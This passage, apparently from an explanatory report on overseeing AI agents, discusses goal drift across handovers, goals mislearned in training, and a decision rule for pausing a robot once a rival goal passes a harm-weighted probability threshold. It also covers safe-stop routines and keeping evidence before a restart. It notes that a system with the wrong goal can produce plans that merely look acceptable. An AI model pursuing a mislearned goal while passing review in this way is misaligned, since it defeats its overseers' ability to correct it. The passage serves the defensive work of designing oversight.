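Menon and colleagues' handovers suggest that even switching to a better model may not help if the new model continues from the same history. Clearing the history removes that source of drift but doesn't correct a goal mislearned in training. Repeated attempts also give a system with the wrong goal more chances to produce a plan that looks acceptable. Agents with the right goal can still be poor at replanning. On *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated retail tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 11.4% when the software tools it needed were blocked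 most severely. Agents had particular trouble when a tool failed without an error message.

The overseer should stop the system before a rival goal reaches even odds. If carrying on with the wrong goal would do 20 times as much harm as a needless pause, it makes sense to stop once the odds on a rival pass 1 to 20, a probability of about 4.8%. In the worked example, that happens at the fourth revision, when the bin's probability is 4.9%. If reviews are expensive, the program can pause the robot and run the control tests before it calls anyone.

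Engineers should decide in advance what the system should do when it stops, and a program separate from the planner should carry out those steps. For example, a robot holding a full mug over a laptop might keep the mug level, move clear of the laptop by a route engineers have already checked, and wait.

The program should save the instruction, images, plans, memory and random seeds before anyone restarts the system, because a restart may erase the evidence. The reviewer can then ask the owner whether the request changed, since analyzing the plans can't establish that. If the problem lies in the history, the robot can start again from the original instruction and a human-checked description of the kitchen. If the robot learned the wrong goal in training, it shouldn't do that task again until engineers have retrained it and tested it in kitchens where the right and wrong goals lead to different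 places.
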